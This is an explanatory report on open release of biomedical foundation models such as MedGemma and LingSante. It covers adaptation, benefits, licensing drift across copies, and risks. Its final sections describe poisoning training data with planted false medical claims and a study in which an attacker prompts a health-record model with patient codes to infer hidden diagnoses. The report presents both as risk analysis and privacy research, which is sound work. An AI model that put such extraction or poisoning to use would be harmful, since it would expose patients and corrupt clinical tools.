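# Open release of pretrained biomedical foundation models: clinical validation and reuse beyond the training domain

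## What is a biomedical foundation model, and what does it mean to release one openly?

A biomedical foundation model is a large machine-learning model that developers train on a broad collection of medical data (X-rays, tissue slides, heart tracings, patient records, medical papers) so that other people can adapt it to many tasks. Google's *Frequently asked questions* for developers who use its health models gives much the same definition. Developers built most older medical AI tools to answer a single question, such as whether a mammogram shows a cancer, and trained them on thousands of examples that specialists had labelled with the answer.

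Many developers now put the trained model itself on the internet. Hospitals, companies and university groups download it, add a small component of their own, and build a diagnostic tool with far less data than they would otherwise need. A patient may then receive a diagnosis from software whose largest component came from people who know nothing about the hospital, its scanners or its patients.

### How a pretrained model becomes a diagnostic tool

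Labels are scarce in medicine because a radiologist or pathologist has to supply each one, but hospitals hold large archives of unlabelled images and records. Self-supervised pretraining uses these unlabelled data by hiding part of each example and training the model to predict it. A developer might cover most of a retinal photograph and train the model to fill in the missing patches, or train a model of health records to predict the next entry in a patient's history. After each attempt, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to make its predictions slightly more accurate.

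A closely related method trains on images paired with text. *MedGemma Technical Report* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh, Jaroensri and colleagues, 2025) presents one example, the image model MedSigLIP, together with the first of Google's MedGemma models. Training moves the model's numerical summary of an image closer to its summary of the matching description and further from its summaries of other images' descriptions. The text partly serves as labels, but nobody had to write it for that purpose.

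Suppose a hospital wants a tool to flag collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its radiologists have labelled 600 films, 150 with a collapsed lung and 450 without. The team sets aside 200 films for testing (50 with a collapsed lung, 150 without) and develops the tool on the other 400, making sure that no patient appears in both sets.

It starts by running each of the 400 films through MedSigLIP without changing the model. MedSigLIP is the backbone (also called the encoder), the pretrained part that the new tool reuses. For each film, it produces an embedding, a list of 1,152 numbers. Films that resemble each other in medically relevant ways tend to have similar lists, though no single number stands for "collapsed lung".

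The team then trains a linear probe, a simple classifier that works on the embeddings while the backbone stays unchanged:

p = σ(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₁₅₂z₁₁₅₂ + b)

Here the z's are the embedding of one film, the w's and b are the 1,153 numbers the team has to learn, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The result, p, is the tool's score for a collapsed lung. An ordinary computer can fit such a probe in seconds. A few hundred labelled cases can be enough because the team leaves the backbone's hundreds of millions of weights unchanged. But with 1,153 adjustable numbers and only 400 films, the probe can still fit chance patterns in the sample, so the team would normally add a penalty that keeps the w's small.

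Google suggests using a probe for tasks such as sorting normal from abnormal X-rays, and fine-tuning where the probe falls short. Fine-tuning trains the backbone further, changing its weights. This can teach the model distinctions that the original embeddings blur, but it needs more computing and usually more labelled films. It also leaves the hospital with a backbone that differs from the one the developer tested. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a variant that needs less computing, keeps the original weights frozen and trains a small set of correction terms that are added to them.

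Developers can also adapt models that write text without changing their weights, by supplying instructions, examples or the hospital's own guidelines each time the model runs. In *MedGemma*, its overview page for developers, Google asks for the same level of validation after this kind of adaptation as after any other.

To evaluate the collapsed-lung tool, the team chooses a threshold, say 0.3, and flags every test film that scores above it. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags. If it flags 45 of the 50 films with a collapsed lung, its sensitivity is 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the tool does not flag. If it leaves 120 of the 150 other films unflagged, its specificity is 80%. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes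 performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen film with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen film without it, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1.0 is perfect ranking.

A doctor can't judge from these three figures alone how far to trust a flag, because that also depends on how common the condition is. In the test set, a quarter of the patients had a collapsed lung. If only 20 of 1,000 emergency patients had one, the tool would flag 18 of them along with 196 patients who didn't, so about one flag in twelve would be right. The test films also came from the same hospital as the training films. External validation, which means testing on patients from institutions that supplied no training data, is a separate and harder test.

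### The main families

Developers have built backbones for most kinds of data that medicine records. The table gives one openly released model for each.

| Family | What the model takes in | An open model |
|---|---|---|
| Pathology | Digitised slides of stained tissue | UNI 2 (Mass General Brigham and Harvard) |
| Radiology | Abdominal CT scans | Merlin (Stanford) |
| Eye | Retinal photographs and cross-sectional retinal scans | RETFound (University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital) |
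| Heart signals | Electrocardiograms | ECG-FM (Toronto) |
| Brain recordings | Electroencephalograms, taken from the scalp | CBraMod (Zhejiang University) |
| Health records | Sequences of coded diagnoses, prescriptions and tests | CLMBR-T-base (Stanford) |
| Medical text | Questions, notes, guidelines, papers | LingSante-3.1-flash (Ant Group) |

Several of these date from 2023 or 2024, and research groups have published rivals since. The families also overlap. According to the *MedGemma 2* entry in Toolome's directory of biology software, Stanford's team pretrained Merlin on CT scans together with codes from health records and radiologists' reports. The MedGemma models take in images, records and text at once.

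### Degrees of openness

Releases described as "open" differ in who can obtain the model and what they may do with it.

With hosted access only, the hospital does not get a copy of the model. It sends its data to a server run by the developer or a cloud company, which returns the model's answers. Google sells its general Gemini models this way, under a contract that covers US health-privacy law. The provider can change or withdraw a hosted model. Google recommends that developers run downloadable weights on their own machines for regulated products that need strict control over changes.

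In a gated release, only people who identify themselves or accept terms can download the weights. Some gates are much stricter than others. To download the first MedGemma from Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish models, a user logs in and agrees to Google's conditions, and the site processes the request immediately, according to Google's model card, *medgemma-27b-it*. (A model card is the document that developers publish with a model to describe its data, tests, uses and limits.) This kind of gate records names and agreements but screens nobody out. The group behind UNI 2, by contrast, accepts requests only from institutional email addresses.

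The openness of a release also depends on its licence, which can restrict what people may do with the weights. UNI 2 is licensed only for non-commercial academic research. MedGemma 2 allows more, but Faisal (2026) points out in *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet* that it comes under Google's own health terms and a list of prohibited uses, whereas Gemma 4, the general model it is built on, has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Permissive licences such as Apache and MIT let anyone use, change and sell the model provided they keep the licence notice. Ant Group released LingSante under the MIT licence.

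The most open releases include the training data and code along with the weights, so that an outsider could in principle rebuild the model and examine what went into it. Google calls its health models "open-weight, not open-source" because some of the code that produced the weights remains private. In medicine, data are a larger obstacle than code. The first MedGemma was trained partly on public collections, such as the MIMIC chest X-rays from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and partly on licensed ones that outsiders cannot get, such as CT scans from a network of US outpatient centres and skin photographs from Colombia and Australia. A developer who wanted to publish everything would need permission to post patients' scans. Medical text is easier to release, and a model called Fully Open Meditron already appears in Toolome's listing.

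A hospital cannot tell from the label alone which kind of release it is dealing with. In the card for one of its LingSante models, Ant Group calls the release "open source" because it has an MIT licence. That licence gives users more freedom than Google's terms do, but it does not by itself give them the training data.

### Two releases from late 2026

The newest large releases come from Google and from Ant Group, the Chinese financial technology company. *Introducing MedGemma 2* (Mohta and Golden, 2026) announced Google's new model on 3 December 2026 as a basis for clinical tools on servers or offline devices. MedGemma 2 is the third round of a series that began in 2025. An intermediate version, MedGemma 1.5, improved the handling of medical images. *Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5* (Golden and Mahvar, 2026) introduced that version in January and describes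 Google's health models as "starting points" for developers to evaluate and adapt.

MedGemma 2 comes in two sizes, 26B and the smaller E4B. The 26B model has 25.2 billion parameters (another word for weights), of which only 3.8 billion are active for each token, or fragment of a word. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reports in *Google推出新一代醫療AI開放模型MedGemma 2 可查病歷、分析醫療影像 手機也能離線執行* (2026) that the 26B model needs about 58 gigabytes of memory, while E4B needs about 18, or 4 to 5 after compression. The 26B model therefore requires a hospital server with a large graphics processor, while the compressed E4B can run offline on a phone or clinic laptop. According to Faisal, Google has published no accuracy scores for the compressed version, so a team that wants to put it on phones has to measure the loss of accuracy itself.

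MedGemma 2's main new feature is tool calling. When a question requires more information, the model can write a query to a hospital's record system in a standard database language or FHIR, the international format for exchanging health records. It can also write a short program that computes a clinical score, for the developer's own secure system to run. E4B also transcribes recorded dictation.

According to Toolome, MedGemma 2 also replaces MedSigLIP with the general-purpose vision encoders of Gemma 4. The collapsed-lung probe described above would not work with it, because the probe's 1,153 numbers are valid only for embeddings from the exact backbone on which the team fitted them. A team that changes the backbone has to fit and test a new probe.

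Ant Group openly released LingSante-3.1-flash on 23 November 2026. The model card, *LingSante-3.1-flash*, published under Ant Group's Hugging Face name, inclusionAI, lists 560 billion parameters, with 25 billion active per token, and a context window (the amount of text the model can process at one time) of a million tokens. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up about 560 gigabytes. The MIT licence lets any clinic use the model, but few clinics own a machine that could run it. A smaller companion model, with 124 billion parameters, takes in images as well as text. In inclusionAI's *LingSante-3.1-air-VL*, Ant Group calls it a research model and "not a medical device".

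*Ant Group Open-Sources LingSante, a 560B Medical AI Model* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the two are the first part of a larger family that Ant Group is releasing in phases. The suite can also predict the risk of more than 150 diseases, according to *螞蟻集團推醫療 AI 開放權重模型 鎖定逾 150 種疾病風險預測* (康, 2026). Unlike MedGemma, LingSante comes out of a consumer service. Ant Group's health app Afu has 150 million users and handles nearly 20 million consultations a day. The Chinese trade news item *蚂蚁百灵开源医疗健康模型LingSante-3.1-flash* (钛媒体) reported on the day of release that the app was already using the flagship model.

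### From the developer to the patient

Several parties usually stand between the published weights and a patient. The model developer pretrains the model and publishes it. Another party, the adapter, fits a probe, fine-tunes the weights or writes the instructions. To sell the result for diagnosis, a company has to become its manufacturer, the party legally responsible for the product under device law. It also has to state an intended use, which covers the medical purpose, the patients and the users for which it offers the device. A hospital then installs the tool, connects it to its scanners and records, and often sets the decision threshold. Patients seldom know that the tool was built on a pretrained model.

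In practice, one organisation can fill several roles. In Tanzania, the health organisation Jacaranda Health fine-tuned an earlier version of MedGemma so that its text-message service for pregnant women and new mothers could work in local languages. Women report symptoms by text, and nurses approve the advice that goes back. Jacaranda is the adapter and runs the service. The hospital with the collapsed-lung probe would be both adapter and user. Ant Group is developer and adapter and also operates a consumer app, and outside developers can now build on the same weights.

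A biomedical foundation model can itself be built from another model. Google made MedGemma 2 by further training Gemma 4, and Ant Group made LingSante-3.1-flash from a general model called Ling-3.1-flash, so a tool built on either one is at least two steps from the original training. According to 自由時報, the MedGemma series has passed 10 million downloads, and developers have published more than 1,000 models derived from it.

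Each party that passes a model on learns little about how it performs afterward. When a hospital runs the weights on its own servers, patient data stay on site, as Google assures its users. Google therefore does not learn how the model performs there unless someone reports it.

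## What is the case for releasing these models openly?

For many hospitals, the main attraction of downloadable weights is that patient data can stay on site. Supporters of open release also argue that a downloaded model stays the same from year to year, that tools built on it need fewer labelled cases, that outsiders can examine it, and that it can reach patients whom commercial products neglect. Most of these benefits require only that a hospital can get the weights, which a gated release can also allow.

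### Patient data stay on site

Bi, Ma and colleagues (2026) make a strong privacy argument for open release in *OpenMedEval*, a test of 172 downloadable language models on mostly Chinese medical examinations. They argue that using a hosted model means sending patient data to another company's server and losing control over what happens to it. A hospital with its own copy can fine-tune the model on its records without showing them to anyone. They call this "a fundamental prerequisite for responsible medical AI deployment".

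Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan processes patient data only inside a closed network, which rules out cloud services, so it needed a model it could run there. In *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents*, Enda, Saito and colleagues (2026) describe how they installed Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot, on a single server in that network. The system has run there since 14 September 2026. On 180 questions about hospital manuals, fee schedules and clinical guidelines, it answered 97% correctly when it could search the documents itself and 11% without them. The development team wrote the questions. The system is not yet connected to the patient record, so staff still have to export files for it.

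Without a local model, someone has to remove identifying details from patient data first. In *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries*, Rust, Frings and colleagues (2025) used the hosted model GPT-4o to rewrite 20 German hospital letters in plain language. Doctors removed names, dates and hospital names by hand, which the team considers impractical in routine care. Removing the dates also seems to have led GPT-4o to present an old diagnosis as current.

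Privacy law does not ban hosted models, however. Bi and colleagues themselves write that US rules prohibit cloud processing of patient data "without proper safeguards", and Google sells its hosted models under a contract meant to supply those safeguards. The argument for local use is therefore strongest for hospitals with closed networks or poor internet connections. Local use also requires paying for hardware. The Hokkaido server has eight Nvidia H200 processors with 1,128 gigabytes of graphics memory in total. *Capacity over TFLOPS* (2026) examined a cheaper option, running models on ordinary computer processors. A 27-billion-parameter model worked if the machine had enough memory, but it was too slow for conversation and suited only jobs that can wait. The team used a general model and artificial records, and did not test the quality of the answers.

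A gated release protects privacy just as well, since the data stay on site however the hospital obtained the file.

### A downloaded version does not change

A hospital that validates a hosted model may find a different model behind the same name a few months later. Providers update hosted models without notice, so Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) recorded the exact model identifier and time of every request when they compared 14 language models on medical questions in *From Small to Large*. Providers also withdraw old versions within months, which makes validation "a recurring obligation", according to Mansuri, Mehta and colleagues (2026) in *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction*. Google gives similar advice about its own products. In *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, which presented the first MedGemma models in *Nature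 Medicine* in October 2026, Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues recommend MedGemma over large hosted models when a developer needs a frozen model for documentation and reliability.

According to Rust and colleagues, *The path forward for large language models in medicine is open*, by Riedemann, Labonne and Gilbert, argues that open models offer the most viable route to approval as a medical device because the manufacturer has more control over the model's architecture, the source of its training data and how it is updated. This was a forecast, since Rust and colleagues noted in May 2025 that regulators had not approved large language models as medical devices.

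Any downloadable model gives a manufacturer two of the three kinds of control, since the manufacturer can inspect the architecture and decide when to update. Control over training data requires much more. A company that builds a device on MedGemma, for instance, can describe the licensed part of the model's training data only as far as Google has. This part of the argument therefore supports fully open releases, which are rare in medical imaging.

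Freezing a model does not keep it accurate. In *Foundation models for radiology*, a position paper from a network of five EU-funded medical imaging projects, de Almeida, Cerdá Alberich and colleagues (2025) warn that performance declines as scanners, software and patients change, unless somebody monitors and updates the model. A hospital with its own copy can at least decide when to change the model and test the new version first.

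Gated weights serve this purpose as well as public ones if the terms let the hospital keep its copy. A provider of hosted models could partly meet this need by promising to keep a version running for a fixed number of years.

### A tool needs fewer labelled cases

The hospital with 600 labelled X-rays in the earlier example could build its tool only because someone else had pretrained the backbone. Mansuri and colleagues at Emory University measured how many examples it takes to adapt a pretrained model to one task. They adapted Gemma-3-12B, a general open-weight model from Google, to read the text of head CT reports and state whether a bleed is acute, subacute, chronic or a mixture of old and new.

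The team removed identifying details from 2,000 real reports, 500 for each type of bleed, and GPT-4o labelled them. GPT-4o also wrote 2,000 artificial reports modelled on real ones. The team then fine-tuned Gemma with LoRA on 200, 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 reports from each set, once by training a small classifier on top of the model and once by training the model to write out its answers. The team tested the resulting 20 models on the same 100 reports, which three senior radiologists had labelled.

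The measure was F1, which combines sensitivity and precision (the share of flags that are right) in a number from 0 to 1, averaged over the four types of bleed. Untuned Gemma scored 0.667 and GPT-4o scored 0.850. The best tuned model scored 0.845, not significantly different from GPT-4o, but only when trained on all 2,000 real reports. Models trained on 2,000 artificial reports scored 0.645 and 0.635, no better than untuned Gemma. The team estimates that the whole process would fit on one consumer graphics card.

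The experiment supports open release less strongly than its headline number suggests. The training labels came from a closed model, so the result also shows how useful closed models are. To get those labels, the team had to send its de-identified reports to OpenAI. Like the closed model, the tuned model did poorly on chronic bleeds (F1 of 0.462, against 0.480 for the closed model), although the test set contained only six such cases. Gemma-3-12B is also a general model, so the study does not show whether medical pretraining reduces the number of labels needed.

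Sellergren and colleagues tested that by comparing MedGemma with Gemma 3, the general model Google built it from. They fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter version of each on three image collections new to MedGemma: chest X-rays with and without a collapsed lung, patches of tissue from bowel cancer slides, and photographs of skin lesions. They trained each model once on all the available images and once on a tenth of them. MedGemma generally did better, and its lead was largest with a tenth of the data. On the chest X-rays, fine-tuned Gemma 3 always gave the most common answer, which makes it useless as a detector. But the team balanced the smaller sample across the diagnoses, and a hospital with few positive cases may be unable to do that.

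MedGemma also did better without any fine-tuning, on data that Google had kept out of its medical training. On two sets of chest X-rays, the small MedGemma reached average F1 scores of 48.1 and 50.1 out of 100, against 32.6 and 32.0 for Gemma 3. In simulated consultations, where the model questions an artificial patient before making a diagnosis, the 27-billion-parameter MedGemma gained 10.8 points. The small versions of both models had trouble following the instructions for that test, and the team judged them poorly suited to it. The abstract also reports gains of 2.6 to 10 points in answering questions about medical images, but those figures match the paper's results for text-only questions. On questions with images, the gains were 2.1 points for the small model and 3.2 for the large one. The 10-point gain was for the large text model with extra computation when answering, which the paper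 does not list for Gemma 3. With F1 scores near 50, the model is a starting point for a diagnostic tool and still needs a lot of work.

All of the paper's authors worked at or for Google, so outside tests are especially important, but their results disagree. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks in *Medmarks* and found that medical training improved almost every score over the base models. On a hard test of telling correct answers from plausible false ones, the small MedGemma scored 0.50 and Gemma 3 scored 0.09. But *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) found that the small MedGemma did worse than its base model on MR-Bench, a test meant to be closer to real clinical reasoning than exam questions are. A result from Nananukul and Kejriwal may explain the difference. When they removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions, the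 two MedGemma models lost 40.0 and 37.6 points, the largest falls of the 12 models compared, so medical training seems to help most with recognising the right answer in a list.

A gated release is enough to provide this benefit to anyone who is granted access. A team wouldn't even need the weights if the developer computed embeddings on its own server, but then the images would have to leave the hospital.

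### Outsiders can examine the model

Published descriptions of a medical model rarely contain enough detail for another group to check it. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* makes this case for eye care, arguing that other researchers need the code, weights and data preparation steps to repeat a result, test for bias or adapt the model to a new setting. It praises RETFound for releasing these openly, and cites radiology reviews that found researchers rarely shared code and documented it poorly when they did. *Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support* (2026) reports a stronger view among researchers, that clinical AI must be built on open models that clinicians can audit.

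Some of these benefits appeared in MedGemma's first year. ReXrank, a public ranking of models that write chest X-ray reports, placed the small MedGemma first on two data sets and in the middle on two others. Google's own tests of that task covered fewer data sets. Outsiders have also found faults in open backbones, including some that their developers had not reported.

Outsiders can test hosted models too, and Nananukul and Kejriwal sent the same questions to open and closed ones. With the weights, an auditor can also test a model on confidential patient data inside a hospital, repeat the test later on an identical model, and study the embeddings directly. The weights do not reveal the training data, however. Nananukul and Kejriwal gave each model only the answer options of an examination question and asked it to reconstruct the question. The strongest model reconstructed about one in four.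 The models may have seen the questions in training or inferred them from distinctive options, and the researchers could not tell which without the training data.

Public release adds more for independent evaluation than it does for privacy or version control. A developer that decides who gets the weights can refuse critics, or require its approval before researchers publish results. Having an independent body control access would reduce that risk, but making the weights public removes it.

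### Rare diseases and poorer health systems

Few companies will fund a diagnostic tool for a few hundred patients, or for patients who cannot pay. Supporters of open release hope that researchers and charities will build such tools on free pretrained models. On 26 November 2026, Meta, which publishes open-weight models, gave three examples from academic projects it supports. At Columbia University, Wolfgang Pernice's group is adapting Meta's DINO image models to microscope images of cells, so that scientists can find signs of rare diseases without knowing in advance what to look for. Pierre Bourdillon, at the Rothschild Hospital Foundation, is developing simulations of seizures that start in different parts of the brain, which doctors could one day compare with a patient's own seizures to locate their source. At Louisiana State University, Peter DeBlieux's team is building a virtual-reality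 coach for medical procedures, which Meta presents as a way to train staff in low-resource settings.

Meta describes all three projects as early-stage and gives no results from patients. It also funded the researchers, so the projects do not show what a clinic could do with the weights alone. DINO is a general image model, so the projects also do not show a need to release specifically medical models.

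The most serious objection comes from tests in the languages that many of the intended patients speak. *HealMed* (2026) tested language models on 1,000 medical questions in each of nine languages, after two medical experts had checked every translation. In Thai, Swahili and Zulu, the five closed models averaged between 79% and 84% on the questions with fixed answers. No open model averaged more than 60%. The average model scored 15 points lower in Swahili than in English, and 29 points lower in Zulu. The comparison favours the closed models, because the open ones dated from 2024 and 2025 while several of the closed ones came out in 2026. Fine-tuning may narrow the gap, and Jacaranda Health adapted MedGemma to local languages in Tanzania before using it.

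*The humanitarian AI paradox*, on mental health care for displaced people, argues that with open weights an aid organisation could adapt a model to regional treatment protocols and run it offline, without sending data to a distant company. But the paper reports no known tests of fine-tuned open models in humanitarian emergencies, and it warns that the duty to make the system safe passes from the developer to the aid organisation.

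Google's login and terms would stop few of these users. But a clinic without an institutional email address could not get UNI 2, and the model's non-commercial licence would prevent a local company from selling a tool built on it.

### Who profits from release

Several companies making these arguments earn money when others use open models. Google gives MedGemma away but sells its Gemini models, and Sellergren and colleagues suggest that developers combine MedGemma with larger models in one system. The virtual-reality project in Louisiana uses Meta's headsets. Ant Group runs a health app on the model it released.

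Other companies sell access to weights they did not make. Nananukul and Kejriwal used a commercial host for MedGemma, and the larger version cost them $20.03 for 3,076 questions, compared with $8.89 for the closed GPT-5.6 Luna. Hokkaido's system uses a web application that the university developed with the company Technoplasm, and Ken Enda, who led the study, is affiliated with both. The *Medmarks* benchmark also has commercial ties, since some of the people behind it work at Prime Intellect, whose hosting service the study used for many of the closed models.

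### Open and closed models in 2026

A hospital that chooses an open model for privacy or stability may give up some accuracy. Several groups measured the difference for language models in 2026. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) compared 12 closed and 44 open models on medical tasks in many languages, and *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested decisions about cancer treatment. The table lists their best scores alongside those from the studies already described. Warner and colleagues report a win rate, which reflects how often a model beats the others.

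| Study | Task | Best open model | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine*, January | Multilingual medical tasks | gpt-oss-120B, 74.7% | 77.3% |
| Warner and colleagues, May | Questions with checkable answers | GLM 4.7, 0.62 | Gemini 3 Pro, 0.66 |
| Warner and colleagues, May | Open-ended questions | Baichuan M3, 0.57 | GPT-5.2, 0.64 |
| *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, August | Cancer treatment decisions | GLM-5.1, 0.325 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.372 |
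| *HealMed*, August | Questions in Thai, Swahili and Zulu | 60% | 84% |
| Nananukul and Kejriwal, November | Medical examinations, multiple choice | DeepSeek V4, 86.8% | Qwen 3.7 Plus, 88.3% |

The closed models lead in every row, though usually by a small margin. On the November examinations, the gap between DeepSeek V4 and the two closed models was within the margin of error on each of the four question sets, although the comparison included no Anthropic or Google Gemini models. Some open models also beat closed ones. *LiveMedBench* (2026) found OpenAI's GPT series in the lead, but the company's open model, gpt-oss-120B, scored 25.0% against 18.3% for Gemini 3 Pro.

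Open and closed models differ in more than accuracy. In the cancer study, the closed model cost 5.5 times as much as the open one and more often recommended treatments that could harm the patient. But Warner and colleagues found that open models generated up to five times as many tokens to reach an answer.

The close examination scores also overstate every model's ability. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer options, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed model, scored highest. Bi and colleagues note that examination results show medical knowledge, and caution that any use on patients would need its own clinical trial, safety assessment and regulatory approval. None of the studies in the table tested a diagnostic tool built on an image backbone.

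The best open models are the hardest to run. The larger DeepSeek V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than the model that fills Hokkaido's server. Across six developers, each developer's smaller model scored an average of 8.7 points below its larger one, and the gap was wider on questions without answer options. The choice among small models mattered even more. On US licensing questions, Qwen 3.5 9B scored 91.9%, while Llama 3.1 8B, an older model of nearly the same size, scored 67.5%.

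## What can go wrong because the weights are public?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer correct, restrict or withdraw them, so a hospital that has downloaded the model can keep using a faulty version for years. Anyone can also alter the weights, copy them and query the model without limit. Hosted models share many of the dangers of open ones, such as wrong answers, so publication is to blame only for harm that hosted access would have made less likely or easier to stop.

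### Nobody can recall a release

Google released the first MedGemma on 20 May 2025. On 9 July it fixed a fault that had weakened the model's performance on images combined with text, according to the release notes in Google's *medgemma-4b-it*. The model's vocabulary had lacked the end-of-image token. Google called the loss of performance "subtle", so users might not have noticed it. Anyone who downloaded the model in those seven weeks has the faulty version until they download it again.

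If Google had hosted the model, it could have made the repair for everyone at once, but this would also have changed the model underneath every tool that a hospital had already validated. Downloaded weights appeal to hospitals because they don't change, but this also means that Google can't repair the copies hospitals already have.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concluded during the Biden administration's review of open models that a released model "cannot later be closed or effectively contained". Stanford HAI's *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which summarises a paper by 25 researchers, also calls release irreversible, because the developer of an open model cannot block a user as the developer of a closed model can.

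Copies make the problem worse, because a developer can't warn people it doesn't know about. Google's own page for the small MedGemma, with its login and terms, recorded 284,977 downloads in the month to late July 2026. Other people have posted copies, and they treat the terms and the model card in different ways:

- litert-community's *MedGemma 1.5 4B IT*, a conversion for phones and other devices, keeps the step for accepting the terms.
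- zero0303, in *medgemma-1.5-4b-it*, reproduces Google's card, with its test results and the name of the terms, but the page shows no step for accepting them.
- lmstudio-community's *medgemma-4b-it-GGUF* offers compressed versions for personal computers. The page links to the terms but leaves out Google's tests and limits.
- DuoNeural's *MedGemma-4B-IT GGUF Quants* offers ten versions, and gives the licence as the general Gemma one instead of Google's health terms. It has no test results and suggests "clinical decision support prototypes" as a use, though it warns that the model cannot replace professional advice.

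Google's MedGemma is also available outside Hugging Face. Ollama, a service for running models on one's own computer, distributes MedGemma 1.5 with the terms attached. AIKosh (2025), an Indian government portal for AI models, lists MedGemma with its licence tagged only as "other".

These differences affect safety because Google uses the model card to warn that MedGemma's outputs are not meant to directly inform diagnosis or treatment, and that developers must validate the model for their own use. Someone who finds the DuoNeural copy first sees neither warning. The lmstudio-community and DuoNeural copies also carry no version number, so a user can't tell from the page whether the file includes the July 2025 fix.

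Larger studies suggest that such losses are common, although none counts medical models separately. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. The licence changed in 15% of 320,065 pairs of a model and its fine-tuned descendant, mostly towards fewer restrictions. Google's general Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on the model to include the Gemma agreement. Developers who changed this licence most often switched to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which don't require that. A descendant's model card was on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives' cards contained wording that marked them as automatically generated.

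Licence conditions seem to be lost more often when a developer builds a model into an application, which in medicine is the part that reaches the patient. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, found that 35.5% of steps from model to application replaced restrictive clauses with a permissive licence. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) followed whole chains from training data through a model to an application and found that 37.5% dropped at least one category of licence condition. The studies used different samples and definitions, so their percentages are only roughly comparable.

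A derivative model's failure to name its parent may matter more than a missing licence. In *Visible but Not Yet Curatable*, Lu, Qian and Jin (2026) examined 191,375 compressed, fine-tuned or otherwise compact models on Hugging Face in May 2026. Only 53.5% named the model they came from in their metadata, and 46.8% carried a licence tag. If a researcher found a serious fault in a parent model, they could not use this metadata to find the descendants that don't name it. The number of derivatives is also uncertain. According to TNW's *Google says Gemma has passed a billion downloads*, Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives of its Qwen models, while Hugging Face counted 151,448 on its site.

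For MedGemma, the immediate effect is probably small, because most people still download the original. The lmstudio-community copy had 521 downloads in a month. But when Google fixes the original, models already fine-tuned from it don't get the fix. Their makers have to repeat the fine-tuning on the new version and test the result.

### Altered copies and corrupted training data

Anyone who can download weights can change them and post the result under a similar name with the original model card. Nothing suggests that zero0303 altered MedGemma, but the card is Google's own text, so a user would have to compare the files to check. LM Studio, the company whose community programme distributes the compressed copies, disclaims any warranty that they are free of errors or viruses and makes users solely responsible for any damage.

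Compressing a model can change its answers, even when no harm is intended. DuoNeural's versions range from 8.5 gigabytes at full precision to 1.3 gigabytes, which it labels "extreme compression". DuoNeural does not report how each step affects accuracy, and a clinic with an old laptop has the strongest reason to choose the smallest file.

With hosted access, a hospital has to trust one provider to run the model it advertises. If the weights are open, the hospital may also have to trust every intermediary between it and the developer, but it can avoid most of that risk by downloading from the developer's own page. A small team that starts from somebody else's fine-tuned version has less protection. When an expert on Lu's team checked 200 papers about such models, only 56 gave clear evidence of a single parent model.

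Corrupted training data threaten open and closed models alike. If somebody plants false medical claims in text on the web, any developer who collects that text may train on it. Outsiders can search published weights for the effects, while only the provider can inspect the weights of a hosted model. But the damage is harder to undo once weights are public, because copies of the corrupted weights stay in use, whereas the provider of a hosted model can retrain it on clean data and switch everyone over.

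Bad data can enter again when a released model is fine-tuned, since each adapter is trained on its own data. *Don't Trust the Label* reports that only 7.1% of Hugging Face models declare their training data in the site's metadata. A hospital that uses a fine-tuned medical model will therefore often have no record of which texts or images it was fine-tuned on.

### Can a model reveal the patients it learned from?

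A model trained on health records should learn from them without reproducing any individual patient's record. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a 36-year-old patient. If the patient has weight loss and a cough and the model predicts tuberculosis, it has generalised from other cases. If the patient has only high blood pressure and knee pain, and the model predicts tuberculosis because this person's record was in its training data, it has memorised the patient.

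The team tested EHRMamba2, a model that generates likely next entries for a coded health record. Its developers trained it on MIMIC-IV, a collection of de-identified hospital records that researchers can obtain, so the team could compare the model's output with the records it was trained on. The team assumed an attacker who can prompt the model and knows either nothing about a patient, only the patient's age, or the first 10, 20 or 50 codes of the patient's record.

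They first measured how closely the model's continuation matched the real record. The match improved as the attacker supplied more codes, but the best matches were short records filled with routine laboratory tests, usually with normal results. They then looked for diagnoses that patients would want to hide. They removed every code directly related to the condition from the prompt, generated many continuations for each patient, and flagged the patient if more than 30% of the continuations contained the diagnosis.

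| Type of diagnosis | Patients who have it | Flagged from age alone | Flagged from 50 codes | Share of those flags that were right | Share of affected patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 4.7% | 0 | 23 | 41% | 1.8% |
| Substance abuse | 6.7% | 0 | 162 | 58% | 8.4% |
| Mental health | 6.0% | 0 | 202 | 72% | 11.4% |

Someone who knows only a patient's age learns nothing from this model. If they know 50 of the patient's codes, a flag is right far more often than chance, but a correct flag doesn't prove that the model memorised the patient's record. For example, one prompt included a very low count of a type of immune cell, and the model predicted HIV, as a doctor might. Another described little more than a 48-year-old with a history of falls, and the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations. The team marked that case for closer examination.

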